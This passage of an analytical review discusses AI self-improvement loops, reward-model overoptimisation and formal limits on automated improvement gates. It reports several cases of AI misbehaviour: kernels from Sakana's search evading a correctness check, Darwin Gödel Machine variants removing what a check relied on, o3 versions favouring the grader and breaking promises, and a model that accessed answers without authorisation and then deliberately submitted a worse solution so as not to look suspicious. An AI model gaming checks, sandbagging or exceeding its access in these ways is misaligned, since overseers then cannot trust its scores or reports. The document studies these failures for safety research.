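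One fixed check accepted any program that compiled, and another rejected short or repetitive programs. The researchers call these "human-style" review because the rules don't change with the model, but no person reviewed the programs. For self-review, the model kept the quarter of its programs that it found most predictable or scored highest. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, before training and after five rounds. Where the researchers tried two versions of a filter, the table gives the better result.

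| Model | Before | No review | Fixed check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1B | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| StarCoder2, 3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama, 7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every loop seriously damaged the models, but these results only weakly support the paper's conclusion that stable self-training needs outside verification. Three of the four models scored higher at the end with self-review than with the fixed checks. On a second benchmark, MBPP+, two models did best with no review. Some of these differences may be noise, since the paper describes its robustness runs as single-seed.

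The fixed checks probably did so little because they were poor tests of whether a program is correct. In the fifth round with Qwen2.5-Coder, about 90% of the programs that passed the compile check ran, compared with 33% in the loop without review, but a program can run and still give the wrong answer. No loop in the code experiment selected programs by whether they gave the right answers. An outside check helps a loop only if it carries information about the quality the designers want. Zhou and colleagues' strict gate for video games did produce several rounds of improvement, mainly in the qualities it tested.

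Another weakness of self-review is that the reviewer changes along with the programs. If the model writes program c with probability p(c) and the reviewer accepts it with probability r(c), then c appears among the accepted programs with a probability proportional to p(c) × r(c). If the reviewer becomes equally likely to accept everything the model is likely to write, r cancels out, and training on accepted programs is the same as training without review. Song, Cai and Zhao call this the rubber-stamp regime. Their filter never reached it because it always kept the top quarter of programs, but in the fifth round only 32% of the programs it kept for Qwen2.5-Coder ran, no better than without review. In the clearest case, the scores a model gave its own programs rose while its benchmark results fell.

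### Why self-rewarding training reinforces confident mistakes

In self-rewarding training, a model scores its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This is most dangerous when the score reflects the model's confidence or the agreement among its answers. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, always with the same wrong answer, and correctly 40% of the time. Each answer's reward is proportional to how often the model gives it. If each round of training multiplies an answer's probability by its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 100%, the wrong answer's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

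The same arithmetic raises the model's accuracy on a question from 60% to 96%. If the model's most common answer is right on most questions, its average score will go up and the training will look successful. On the other questions, the training can't correct the model's usual mistake and instead makes the model almost certain of it. The training also removes the disagreement between the model's samples, which was the only internal sign of a problem.

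Real rewards are less crude than this, but several results suggest the same problem. *ForTIFAI* shows that a model was much more confident in text it had generated than in text it had not seen. Chen and colleagues report that self-rewarding loops end up exploiting their own judges, a form of reward hacking.

Having another model from the same family act as the judge may not solve the problem. Zenil and colleagues had 26 versions of open language models predict sequences of digits, and compared the predictions with those of a large set of simple rules. The part of the predictions that no mixture of the rules could explain correlated at 0.47 between models of the same family and 0.29 between models of different families. The researchers call this finding exploratory, and predicting digits is very different from judging answers, but the finding suggests that related models may share some errors.

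### What self-play needs

In self-play, a model generates its own tasks or opponents and trains on the results. Chess programs have learned this way without collapsing, even when they generated essentially all of their own games. Zenil and colleagues point out that the rules and the definition of a win stay fixed outside the program, so the loop is not really closed.

The rules of chess provide both data gating and reward grounding. Data gating controls what can enter the training data, which in chess is limited to games made up of legal moves from a legal position. Reward grounding means that something other than the player's opinion decides who won. For language models, developers have to build both, and neither is enough alone.

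Suppose one copy of a model writes programming tasks with tests, and another copy solves them. Even though the reward comes from running the tests, the solver can earn it for a wrong program if a test contradicts the description of its task. If the task writer earns a reward whenever the solver fails, it earns the most by writing impossible tasks. If the tasks are so easy that every attempt passes, every attempt gets the same reward and the solver learns nothing. The loop therefore needs a filter that admits only tasks that are consistent, solvable and hard enough to be useful.

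Even when the gate selects good tasks, training will reinforce confident mistakes on them if the solver's reward is the model's own opinion of the solution. This is probably why self-play has worked best in games, code and mathematics, where rules, program runs or proof checkers can supply much of both the gate and the reward.

### How far the argument reaches

Zenil and colleagues also compared a closed loop with loops that receive outside evidence in an experiment. They chose 48 hidden rules, each generating a sequence of zeros and ones. A learner saw the first eight digits of a sequence and looked for a rule that fitted them. It then added one digit at a time to its evidence over 14 cycles. In the closed loop, each new digit was the learner's own prediction. In the second loop, it was the true digit at a random position, and in the third, it was the true digit at the position where the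 learner was most uncertain. The learner was tested on predicting the next 64 digits.

| Source of each new digit | Final accuracy | Rules recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own prediction | 0.538 | 2.1% |
| The truth, at a random position | 0.990 | 87.5% |
| The truth, at the most uncertain position | 1.000 | 100% |

Guessing would score about 0.5, so the closed loop learned almost nothing. Outside evidence at random positions raised accuracy by 0.452. In all three loops, the learner's rule fitted all the evidence it had accepted, so a developer who checked only internal consistency could not have told the loops apart.

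The gap is less informative than its size suggests, because the "verifier" gave the learner the right answers instead of judging its proposals. By the end, the successful learners had 22 true digits, while the closed loop still had eight. A learner that adds its own predictions to its evidence can only confirm the rule it already favours, so the result follows almost directly from the design. The closed loop also stayed flat instead of getting worse, and the learner was a search through small programs, not a language model.

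The paper's subtitle says that self-improvement and the "Singularity" are not near without "symbolic model synthesis", by which it means building and testing explicit structures such as programs, equations or causal models. The experiment can't support such a broad conclusion about AI progress, because the loops that companies describe rely on tests, timings and human goals, so they are not closed in this sense. The body of the paper is more careful. It counts a neural network that builds and tests such structures as doing symbolic model synthesis, says that frontier systems already include some of this, and gives no date for advanced AI.

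The narrower claim, that a model that learns only to imitate its predecessor can at best reproduce it, is much better supported. In practice, sampling and training errors usually make the new model worse. There may be exceptions. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive learners can settle on a stable, structured dataset, although the analysis covers only linear networks.

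Nobody knows how little outside information is enough to prevent collapse. In theory, its share can shrink towards zero if it shrinks slowly enough. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that mixes in a fraction of the true distribution at each step. The original error eventually disappears if the fractions are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because their sum grows without limit, but half of it remains forever if they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The calculation omits sampling noise, which requires larger and larger samples as the outside share falls.

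The amount of synthetic data that causes degradation varies across experiments. Keeping 10% of the original data nearly prevented the decline in Shumailov and colleagues' small model. In the code experiment, a model trained on programs that had passed an execution filter kept 25% of its original score, but only 18% when 5% fresh, verified data was added. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) cites work in which modest amounts of synthetic data at first improved a language model, and a report that an image generator collapsed when only 3% of its training data was synthetic.

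These studies differ in their models, tasks and training methods, and the share of outside data may be the wrong thing to measure. A proof checker can reject every false proof without contributing any training text. A large batch of human text, however, may teach a model nothing about the errors it makes.

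## How improvement loops raise the score without improving the system

A loop with a fixed evaluator outside the model tests candidates against more than the model's own opinions. But evaluators rate some candidates too highly, and a loop that keeps the top scorers will keep many of the overrated ones.

### Why selection favours errors

Suppose the bug-fixing agent proposes 100 new harnesses, each with a true repair rate of 52%, the same as the incumbent's. Each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. A harness picked at random will score about 52%, but the best of the 100 will score about 61% on average. A gate with a five-point margin would accept it, even though it is no better than the incumbent. The effect would be smaller in practice because the harnesses are all tested on the same 200 bug reports, so their errors would be partly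 correlated.

If the harnesses do differ in quality, part of the gain is real. Let X be a candidate's true quality and Z an independent error that averages zero, so that the score is s = X + Z. If both follow normal distributions, the expected true quality of a candidate with score s is

E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Half of the apparent gain is real when quality and error have equal variance, but only a quarter is real when the error has three times the variance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

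Noise of this kind makes the score too optimistic, but it cannot make quality fall as the score rises. That happens only if the evaluator's errors get worse as candidates become more unusual. For example, an evaluator may learn to reward length because longer answers were usually better in its training examples. Hard selection then produces answers far longer than any of those examples, where extra length no longer helps and may do harm. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart, and report seeing optimised models write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

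### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured the effect on reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a small reward model and tracked the scores the large one gave them.

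One way to optimise is best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. As n grows, the chosen answers become less typical of what the model normally writes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far they have moved. It is the average, over the chosen answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection makes an answer than the original model did. For best-of-n,

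KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and counting true quality from its starting level, the researchers found that

R(d) = d(a − bd).

The constant a is how fast quality rises at first, and b is how fast errors reduce the gain. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, quality peaks at d = 5 and returns to its starting level at d = 10. Beyond that, the optimised answers are worse than the model's answers before optimisation, while the small reward model's score continues to rise.

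With those values, best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers to reach the peak at d = 5. With a worse evaluator (b = 0.25), quality peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers. Choosing from 10,000 answers then gives slightly lower quality (0.81) than choosing from ten (0.83) and takes a thousand times as much compute.

Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model to write high-scoring answers, followed a similar curve, R(d) = d(a − b log d). But it moved the model much further for the same effect, so d is not a fair way to compare the two methods.

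Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, a common precaution, worked no better than stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Later work suggests that the rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a model directly on preference data, and measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the shape of the curve is better established than the exact equation. Correcting for answer length did not remove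 the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data in the original study but found no explicit law for its effect, so a developer can't use their results to calculate how much more feedback a longer optimisation needs.

The 2022 experiment probably understates the problem for two reasons. It used a model's scores as the "true" quality, so it leaves out cases where human labellers prefer answers that only look good. The models were also too weak to manipulate an evaluator on purpose, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could.

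### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the startup Sakana AI presented a system for speeding up kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations, such as multiplying matrices, on graphics chips. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) described it as the first comprehensive framework of agents for discovering and optimising kernels automatically. Language models translated operations from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, into kernels. An evolutionary search then looked for faster versions, which had to pass a correctness test. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted Sakana's claim of "speedups as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch's kernels.

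Sakana had published the kernels, so other people could run them. Users of the social network X soon found that the speed-ups did not hold up. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, one user measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced the problem to a subtle mistake in the code. Sakana published a correction two days after the report's date. In it, as reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana thanked the user main_horse for testing the kernels and discovering that the system had found a way to cheat. A flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory had let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

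When Anthropic had Claude accelerate training code, a speedup was useful only if the code still computed the right answer, so the correctness check mattered as much as the timing. A kernel that skips the computation can be faster than any kernel that does it. If even one in a thousand candidates gets past the check this way, a search for the fastest kernel will tend to find that one and build on it. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to cheat, because the search keeps whatever scores highest.

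Sakana's staff had also looked at the results before announcing them. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the claimed speed-ups came from in-house testing and that outside analysts failed to reproduce them. The analysts measured the same kernels without relying on Sakana's evaluation code.

Seven months later, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions, and added language models that filter out incorrect kernels before the hardware tests. The paper reports that the new system's kernels still beat PyTorch in practical applications, so the approach had some merit. The flaw was not unique to Sakana. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* describes several recurring ways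 of passing another kernel benchmark's checks without doing the task. It also strengthens the tests and gives guidance on judging whether a claimed speed-up is plausible.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the 2000s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such a proof for most changes to a real AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system changes its own code and then measures the result on programming benchmarks.

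The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and a simple harness with two tools. The agent reads the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature for itself and adds it to its own code. The new agent joins an archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system then picks another parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. Keeping weaker agents is useful because one of them may lead to a better design several steps later.

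Over 80 rounds, performance on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves better editing tools and ways of reviewing their own work, among other things. Runs did worse without the archive or when the original agent made all the changes.

Most of this gain appears to be real. Picking the best of 80 agents inflates the final score a little, but luck is unlikely to account for 30 points. The agents also studied logs from the same benchmark that scored them, which could have taught them habits useful only there, but Zhang and colleagues found that the improvements carried over to other language models and benchmarks.

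In a separate experiment, the system was asked to fix a fault in coding agents, which sometimes report that they have run a tool, such as a test suite, when they have not. The researchers wrote a check that looked for signs of real tool use in the agent's records. Some variants cheated by removing what the check relied on, so they scored well without fixing the fault. The researchers discovered this themselves by reviewing the changes the agents had made to their code.

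So the same method produced real improvement on one measure and cheating on another, probably because the agents could not rewrite the SWE-bench tests, but the check for false reports depended on code they could edit. The check therefore wasn't external validation, even though people had written it.

Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and the rule for choosing parents fixed, but some other systems let the agent change more of the loop. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making changes is itself editable. A better procedure may speed up every later improvement, but making it editable also makes it harder to keep the evaluator out of the agent's reach. The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent with a higher benchmark score is also better at improving itself. One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, addresses this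 assumption. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by a measure taken over an agent's whole line of descendants.

### Models that learn what the grader rewards

The Darwin Gödel Machine kept the model's weights fixed, so whatever its variants did to raise their scores remained in their code. Reinforcement learning does change the weights, and can leave a model with a lasting tendency to pursue a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

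Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that optimises for the grader's approval behaves identically to one that aims to do the job whenever the grader rewards good work. Telling the model in its prompt what the grader rewards does not solve this, since a capable model may recognise the test and adjust its answers. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for misaligned behaviour, instead changed the model's beliefs through training.

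Researchers took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents said that the grader prefers one coding style and that users prefer another. For the other copy, they said the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model prioritises the grader's preferences over users'. The documents described only preferences, never how models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

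They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, although the trend was stronger on some tests than others. The versions differed much less when the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and developers.

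In one test, the model promised a supervisor that it would be honest, then faced a task it could complete only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about as often (close to 87%) before it saw any of the documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty therefore mattered most, and it made the model keep its word. This kind of honesty is worrying because it would disappear if the model came to believe that the grader wanted something else.

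Training in reward hacking makes a model shift further towards the grader's preference. The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted by 33 percentage points on average, while a version that had learned to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a training-course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

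The variety of training tasks may affect which ways of raising the score a model learns. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 episodes, split evenly between kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced about 1,000 times if there are ten kinds, but only about ten times if there are 1,000. A habit of working out what the grader rewards is useful on every kind of task, so training can reinforce it throughout, however varied the tasks are.

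*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, develops a mathematical framework that describes quantitatively why some traits become more common during training, so that researchers can compare and test such arguments. *Physics of RL* works through the argument about variety with a toy model in which reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided that the training is varied enough.

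Developers usually add more varied tasks when a model has learned a narrow trick, but if real training works this way, that remedy may fail. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns full marks on the new tasks too. But a general strategy need not be bad. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that call for truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk, to study whether good behaviour can also spread beyond the situations in training.

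### When the trained model proposes the next change

In an improvement loop, the model trained in one round may be the proposer in the next. This can change β, the share of useless changes that the gate accepts, because β depends on the proposer as well as the evaluator. In the earlier example, where one proposal in ten was a real improvement, a β of 2% meant that about five in six accepted changes were real. If the next model is better at predicting what the gate accepts and β rises to 10%, only half of the accepted changes are real, even though the evaluator is unchanged.

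The score would not reveal the decline, because a model that wins approval for more of its proposals looks like a better researcher whether its ideas have improved or it has only become better at predicting what will be approved. Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run, not a succession of models that design each other's training, so how fast β would rise in practice is unknown.

The proposer may also design the tasks and graders that train its successor, and flaws in these can persist into later rounds. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* studied four test environments in which models learned shortcuts, such as appearing safe only when a situation looked like a test. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove. In some cases the shortcut became more common while the model's ordinary score stayed the same or rose, so a gate that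 compares only ordinary scores would have accepted the model.

The same difficulty applies to safety tests as to tests of ability, because a reward-seeker has reason to do well on both. Training against a bad behaviour may only teach the model where that behaviour will lose points. Reading the model's reasoning only partly helps. Højmark and colleagues ran targeted tests on two versions of o3, which discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

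Reviewers can no longer rely on implausibly good results to reveal cheating. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A plausibility check would catch a hundredfold speed-up, but would miss cheating that produces a believable one.

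How far this applies depends on the loop. A loop that edits only a harness does not add to the model's reward-seeking, although the model may already have some from its original training. The o3 versions also had no safety training, and such training might have weakened the tendency or merely hidden it.

### Whether patches are enough

Some people would see these failures as ordinary bugs. Sakana's evaluation code mishandled memory, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's check relied on something the agents could edit. Developers can fix both mistakes, and a good engineer might have avoided them.

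Evidence suggests that better evaluators reduce cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, contains at least nine problems whose tests contradict or go beyond the written instructions. Agents cheated much more often on these than on the rest, which is unsurprising because an honest solution to some of them would almost certainly fail. Correcting the tests would remove much of the incentive to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) likewise treats hardening the environment (closing off ways for an agent to cheat) as a practical defence to measure.

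Agents cheat even when an honest solution is available. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven frontier agents machine-learning tasks that contained optional shortcuts to a higher score. Its graders judged that the agents had hacked the reward in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted solutions they had recognised as invalid. The tasks were artificial and contained known shortcuts, so this rate doesn't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. It suggests, though, that developers can't rely on agents not to exploit a flaw they find. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that frontier models also exploited the evaluation in realistic tasks that involved making software faster, where nobody had planted a shortcut.

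Patching also has to keep up with the number of attempts. Suppose each proposal has a one-in-1,000 chance of exploiting a flaw. The chance that at least one of 3,000 proposals does so is 95%. If a patch makes this ten times less likely for each proposal, the chance falls to 26%, which is still far from safe. Even with the patch, the chance is 95% again over 30,000 proposals. If the exploit scores higher than any legitimate candidate, one success is enough for the search to select it.

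Someone also has to notice a flaw before it can be patched. Outsiders found Sakana's flaw by running the kernels, and researchers found the Darwin Gödel Machine's by reading the code. In both cases, the scores had looked like success. NIST, the US standards institute, now warns evaluators that they increasingly need to guard against loopholes in their tasks, particularly when agents can run code or use the internet.

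Developers can also replace the evaluator regularly instead of waiting for it to fail. Gao and colleagues calculated what this might achieve in reinforcement learning if people supply fresh judgments and the developer trains a new reward model on them at each of k stages. For the same total distance d, true quality becomes

R(d) = d(a − b log d + b log k).

With a = 1, b = 0.3 and d = 10, a single reward model gives a quality of 3.1, and four successive ones give 7.3. The gain comes entirely from the term with b, which mostly reflects errors on unusual answers. Replacing the reward model doesn't change the loss from ordinary noise, which is part of a. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from one stage to the next, which is doubtful if the model is getting better at predicting its graders.

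## What an automatic gate can and cannot guarantee

Better tests, patches and fresh reward models make an automatic gate harder to fool. But *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that any automatic gate that accepts every real improvement can be fooled by some proposer.

In this model, the incumbent p, the candidate q and the gate are all computer programs. The gate reads p and q and always finishes with a verdict, accept or reject. It is sound if T(q) > T(p) for every candidate it accepts, where T is true performance. It is complete if it accepts every candidate with T(q) > T(p). In the earlier notation, a sound gate has β = 0 and a complete gate has α = 100%, whatever the proposer submits. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

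### A candidate that every gate misjudges

The proof uses a very simple measure of performance. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. The incumbent outputs 0. Suppose someone has built a gate that is both sound and complete, and the proposer submits a candidate q with these instructions:

1. Run the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, output 1.

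The gate always finishes, so it must either accept or reject q. If it accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than the incumbent, so the gate is not sound. If it rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is a real improvement, so the gate is not complete. Therefore, no gate can be both sound and complete.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can work with a full copy of itself, so q can run the gate on its own code without circularity. In the bug-fixing example, q would be a harness that contains a copy of the gate, runs it to determine whether q will pass, and repairs bugs properly only if q won't.

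The same argument works for any measure that depends only on what a program does, as long as programs don't all score the same. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part is close to Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no program can always decide such questions about other programs' behaviour. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate. They also wrote the main proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check every step.

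A weaker guarantee is also impossible: no program can pick a real improvement from every list that contains one. Suppose the first program on the list outputs 0 if the picker chooses it and 1 otherwise, and all the others are copies of the incumbent. If the picker chooses the first program, its choice is not an improvement. If it chooses anything else, or nothing, it misses the only improvement. This holds even if the picker can read the code that generates the list.

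### Coin flips, secrecy and stronger supervisors

Letting the gate flip coins does not avoid this result, even though the proof relies on the candidate q computing the gate's verdict in advance. Suppose the gate accepts each real improvement with a probability of at least 2/3, and anything else with a probability of at most 1/3. Another program could run this gate on every possible sequence of flips and calculate the probability of acceptance. For example, if the gate used three flips and accepted in six of the eight cases, the probability would be 75%. Accepting whenever the probability is at least half would then give a sound and complete gate without any coin flips, which the proof has already ruled out.

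Keeping the gate's code secret prevents the proposer from writing q, but q still exists, so the guarantee is still false. Moser and colleagues therefore describe secrecy as a defence against a specific attacker. Secrecy also weakens over time, because every verdict and reviewer's comment helps the proposer learn to predict the gate. A proposer with no feedback could not tailor candidates to the gate, but few loops could work that way.

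Developers could also hand the decision to a more capable AI system. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that this only moves the problem to the supervisor, because a supervisor able to audit any general system must itself be a general system. The same limit would then apply to that supervisor and to every supervisor above it.

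### How often the hard cases arise

These worst-case results show that every gate misjudges some candidate, but not that a real loop will ever produce that candidate or that self-improvement fails in practice. Rejecting q also does very little harm, since nobody needs a bug-fixer that works only when its gate rejects it.

Some hard cases involve no self-reference, however. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that reads programs and decides whether they may run. One program checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. A test of a million steps found no violation, but no finite test can show that the program will never perform the action.

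Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% eventually performed the forbidden action. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30% of the violating programs. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed only two, and a 128-step test missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the difficulty comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones.

That is reassuring about random programs, but an improvement loop builds on whatever has passed the gate, so misjudged candidates may be much more common in the loop than in a random sample. The simulation cannot show how much more common they are.

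### What a time limit restores

The proof sets no limit on how long programs can run. Real benchmarks have timeouts, and Moser and colleagues show that a timeout restores the guarantee for the measured score, S. Each candidate gets a fixed number of steps, and a later answer counts as a failure. The number of proposals and the time allowed for generating each one are also finite, so the gate can run every candidate up to the limit and pick one that scores higher than the incumbent, if any does.

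The candidate q no longer causes trouble. It would have to run the whole gate inside itself, but the gate takes longer than the time limit because it runs candidates for the full limit. So q times out and scores 0, and the gate correctly rejects it.

However, Pérez-Acle proves that, under a time limit, a checker that is right about every program must sometimes take roughly as long as the limit itself. If it were much faster, a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted before time ran out. Pérez-Acle built eight checkers, wrote a program to defeat each one, and tested them with limits from eight to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that ran the program for the full time was always right. The other seven were wrong at every limit, including one that ran the program for half the time and one that searched the program's code for the forbidden action.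 A fast preliminary check can still save time on ordinary candidates, but it must sometimes be wrong or return no answer.

The limit must also cover the whole agent. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) points out that an agent that repeatedly calls a language model may never stop, even if the model is forced to stop after a fixed number of steps on each call.

### How the true score can fall with every accepted update

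Even a perfect gate for S can let T fall. Moser and colleagues construct an example, shown here with ten tasks. The original agent solves all ten, but too slowly to meet the time limit. Each update makes the agent fast on one task and causes it to fail another.

| Accepted updates | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
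| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate correctly accepts all five updates because the measured score rises each time. No candidate cheats or tries to predict the gate. Rejecting any update that fails a task the previous version passed would not help, because the earlier version solved every lost task too late and the gate had already counted it as a failure.

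A bug-fixing agent could drift in this way if the benchmark limited it to ten minutes per bug report. An update that makes the agent give up early on hard bugs would not lower its score, even if the agent used to solve those bugs in an hour.

A longer time limit reveals the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the limit short in each round and occasionally re-testing with a longer one. The re-test has to include an earlier version. The final version in the table scores 5 under either limit, so the loss shows up only in comparison with the original, which scores 10 when given more time. Re-testing after every second update would catch the decline at a score of 8, if the developer had kept the original and could go back to it.

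This reduces the risk but does not remove it, because the same construction works with solutions that are too slow even for the longer limit. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any bounded checking scheme that doesn't arbitrarily reject good evidence has this weakness, since some sequence of self-modifications will pass at every stage while violating the property the scheme is meant to protect. It is an open question how fast drift could grow if the proposer learned the re-testing schedule. A longer limit also reveals only losses that come from slowness. If updates worsen something the benchmark doesn't measure, such as how easy the code is to maintain, someone has to measure that separately.

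### The cost of accepting only proved improvements

The Gödel machine, described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), changes its code only after proving that making the change now is worth more than leaving the code as it is. This design gives up completeness to keep soundness. The machine's initial code contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own program, what is known about its environment, and its goal. The machine may rewrite that goal, but only if the new goal is provably better by the standard of the old one.

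This soundness depends on the axioms and the logic. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful change is useful. The logic also has to support reasoning about the machine's own successors, but Fallenstein and Soares (2014) warn in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* that a system with too much power to reason about itself can become inconsistent, which would let it prove any statement.

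Schmidhuber recognised that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove. Moser and colleagues show that any gate that accepts only provable improvements misses infinitely many real ones. A computer can list every change the gate would accept by going through all possible proofs in order, but no computer can list every real improvement. In their simple model, a change is an improvement only if the old program never outputs 1, and if the old program runs forever, no amount of waiting can confirm this. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to its list by hand would make the list complete, which is impossible.

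Some of the safe programs that a checker fails to approve are short. Pérez-Acle took four simple checkers that never approve an unsafe program and, for each, built a safe program that the checker could not approve. Each program was less than 1,000 characters longer than its checker.

Despite these omissions, a sound gate can accept far more changes than a statistical one when the tolerance for error is very low. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares the two for gates that screen changes for safety. Suppose a classifier's scores for safe and unsafe changes form bell curves one standard deviation apart. If the classifier may accept only one in a million unsafe changes, it can accept only about 87 in a million safe ones. A sound verifier that can prove half of the safe changes safe accepts 500,000 in a million.

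The size of this gap depends on the assumptions. With curves three standard deviations apart, the classifier could accept about 40,000 changes under the same formula. The assumption that a verifier can prove half of all safe changes safe may also be optimistic. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Scrivens's verifier accepted 35% of safe changes, and its guarantee still relied on estimates of how sensitive the model was to changes.

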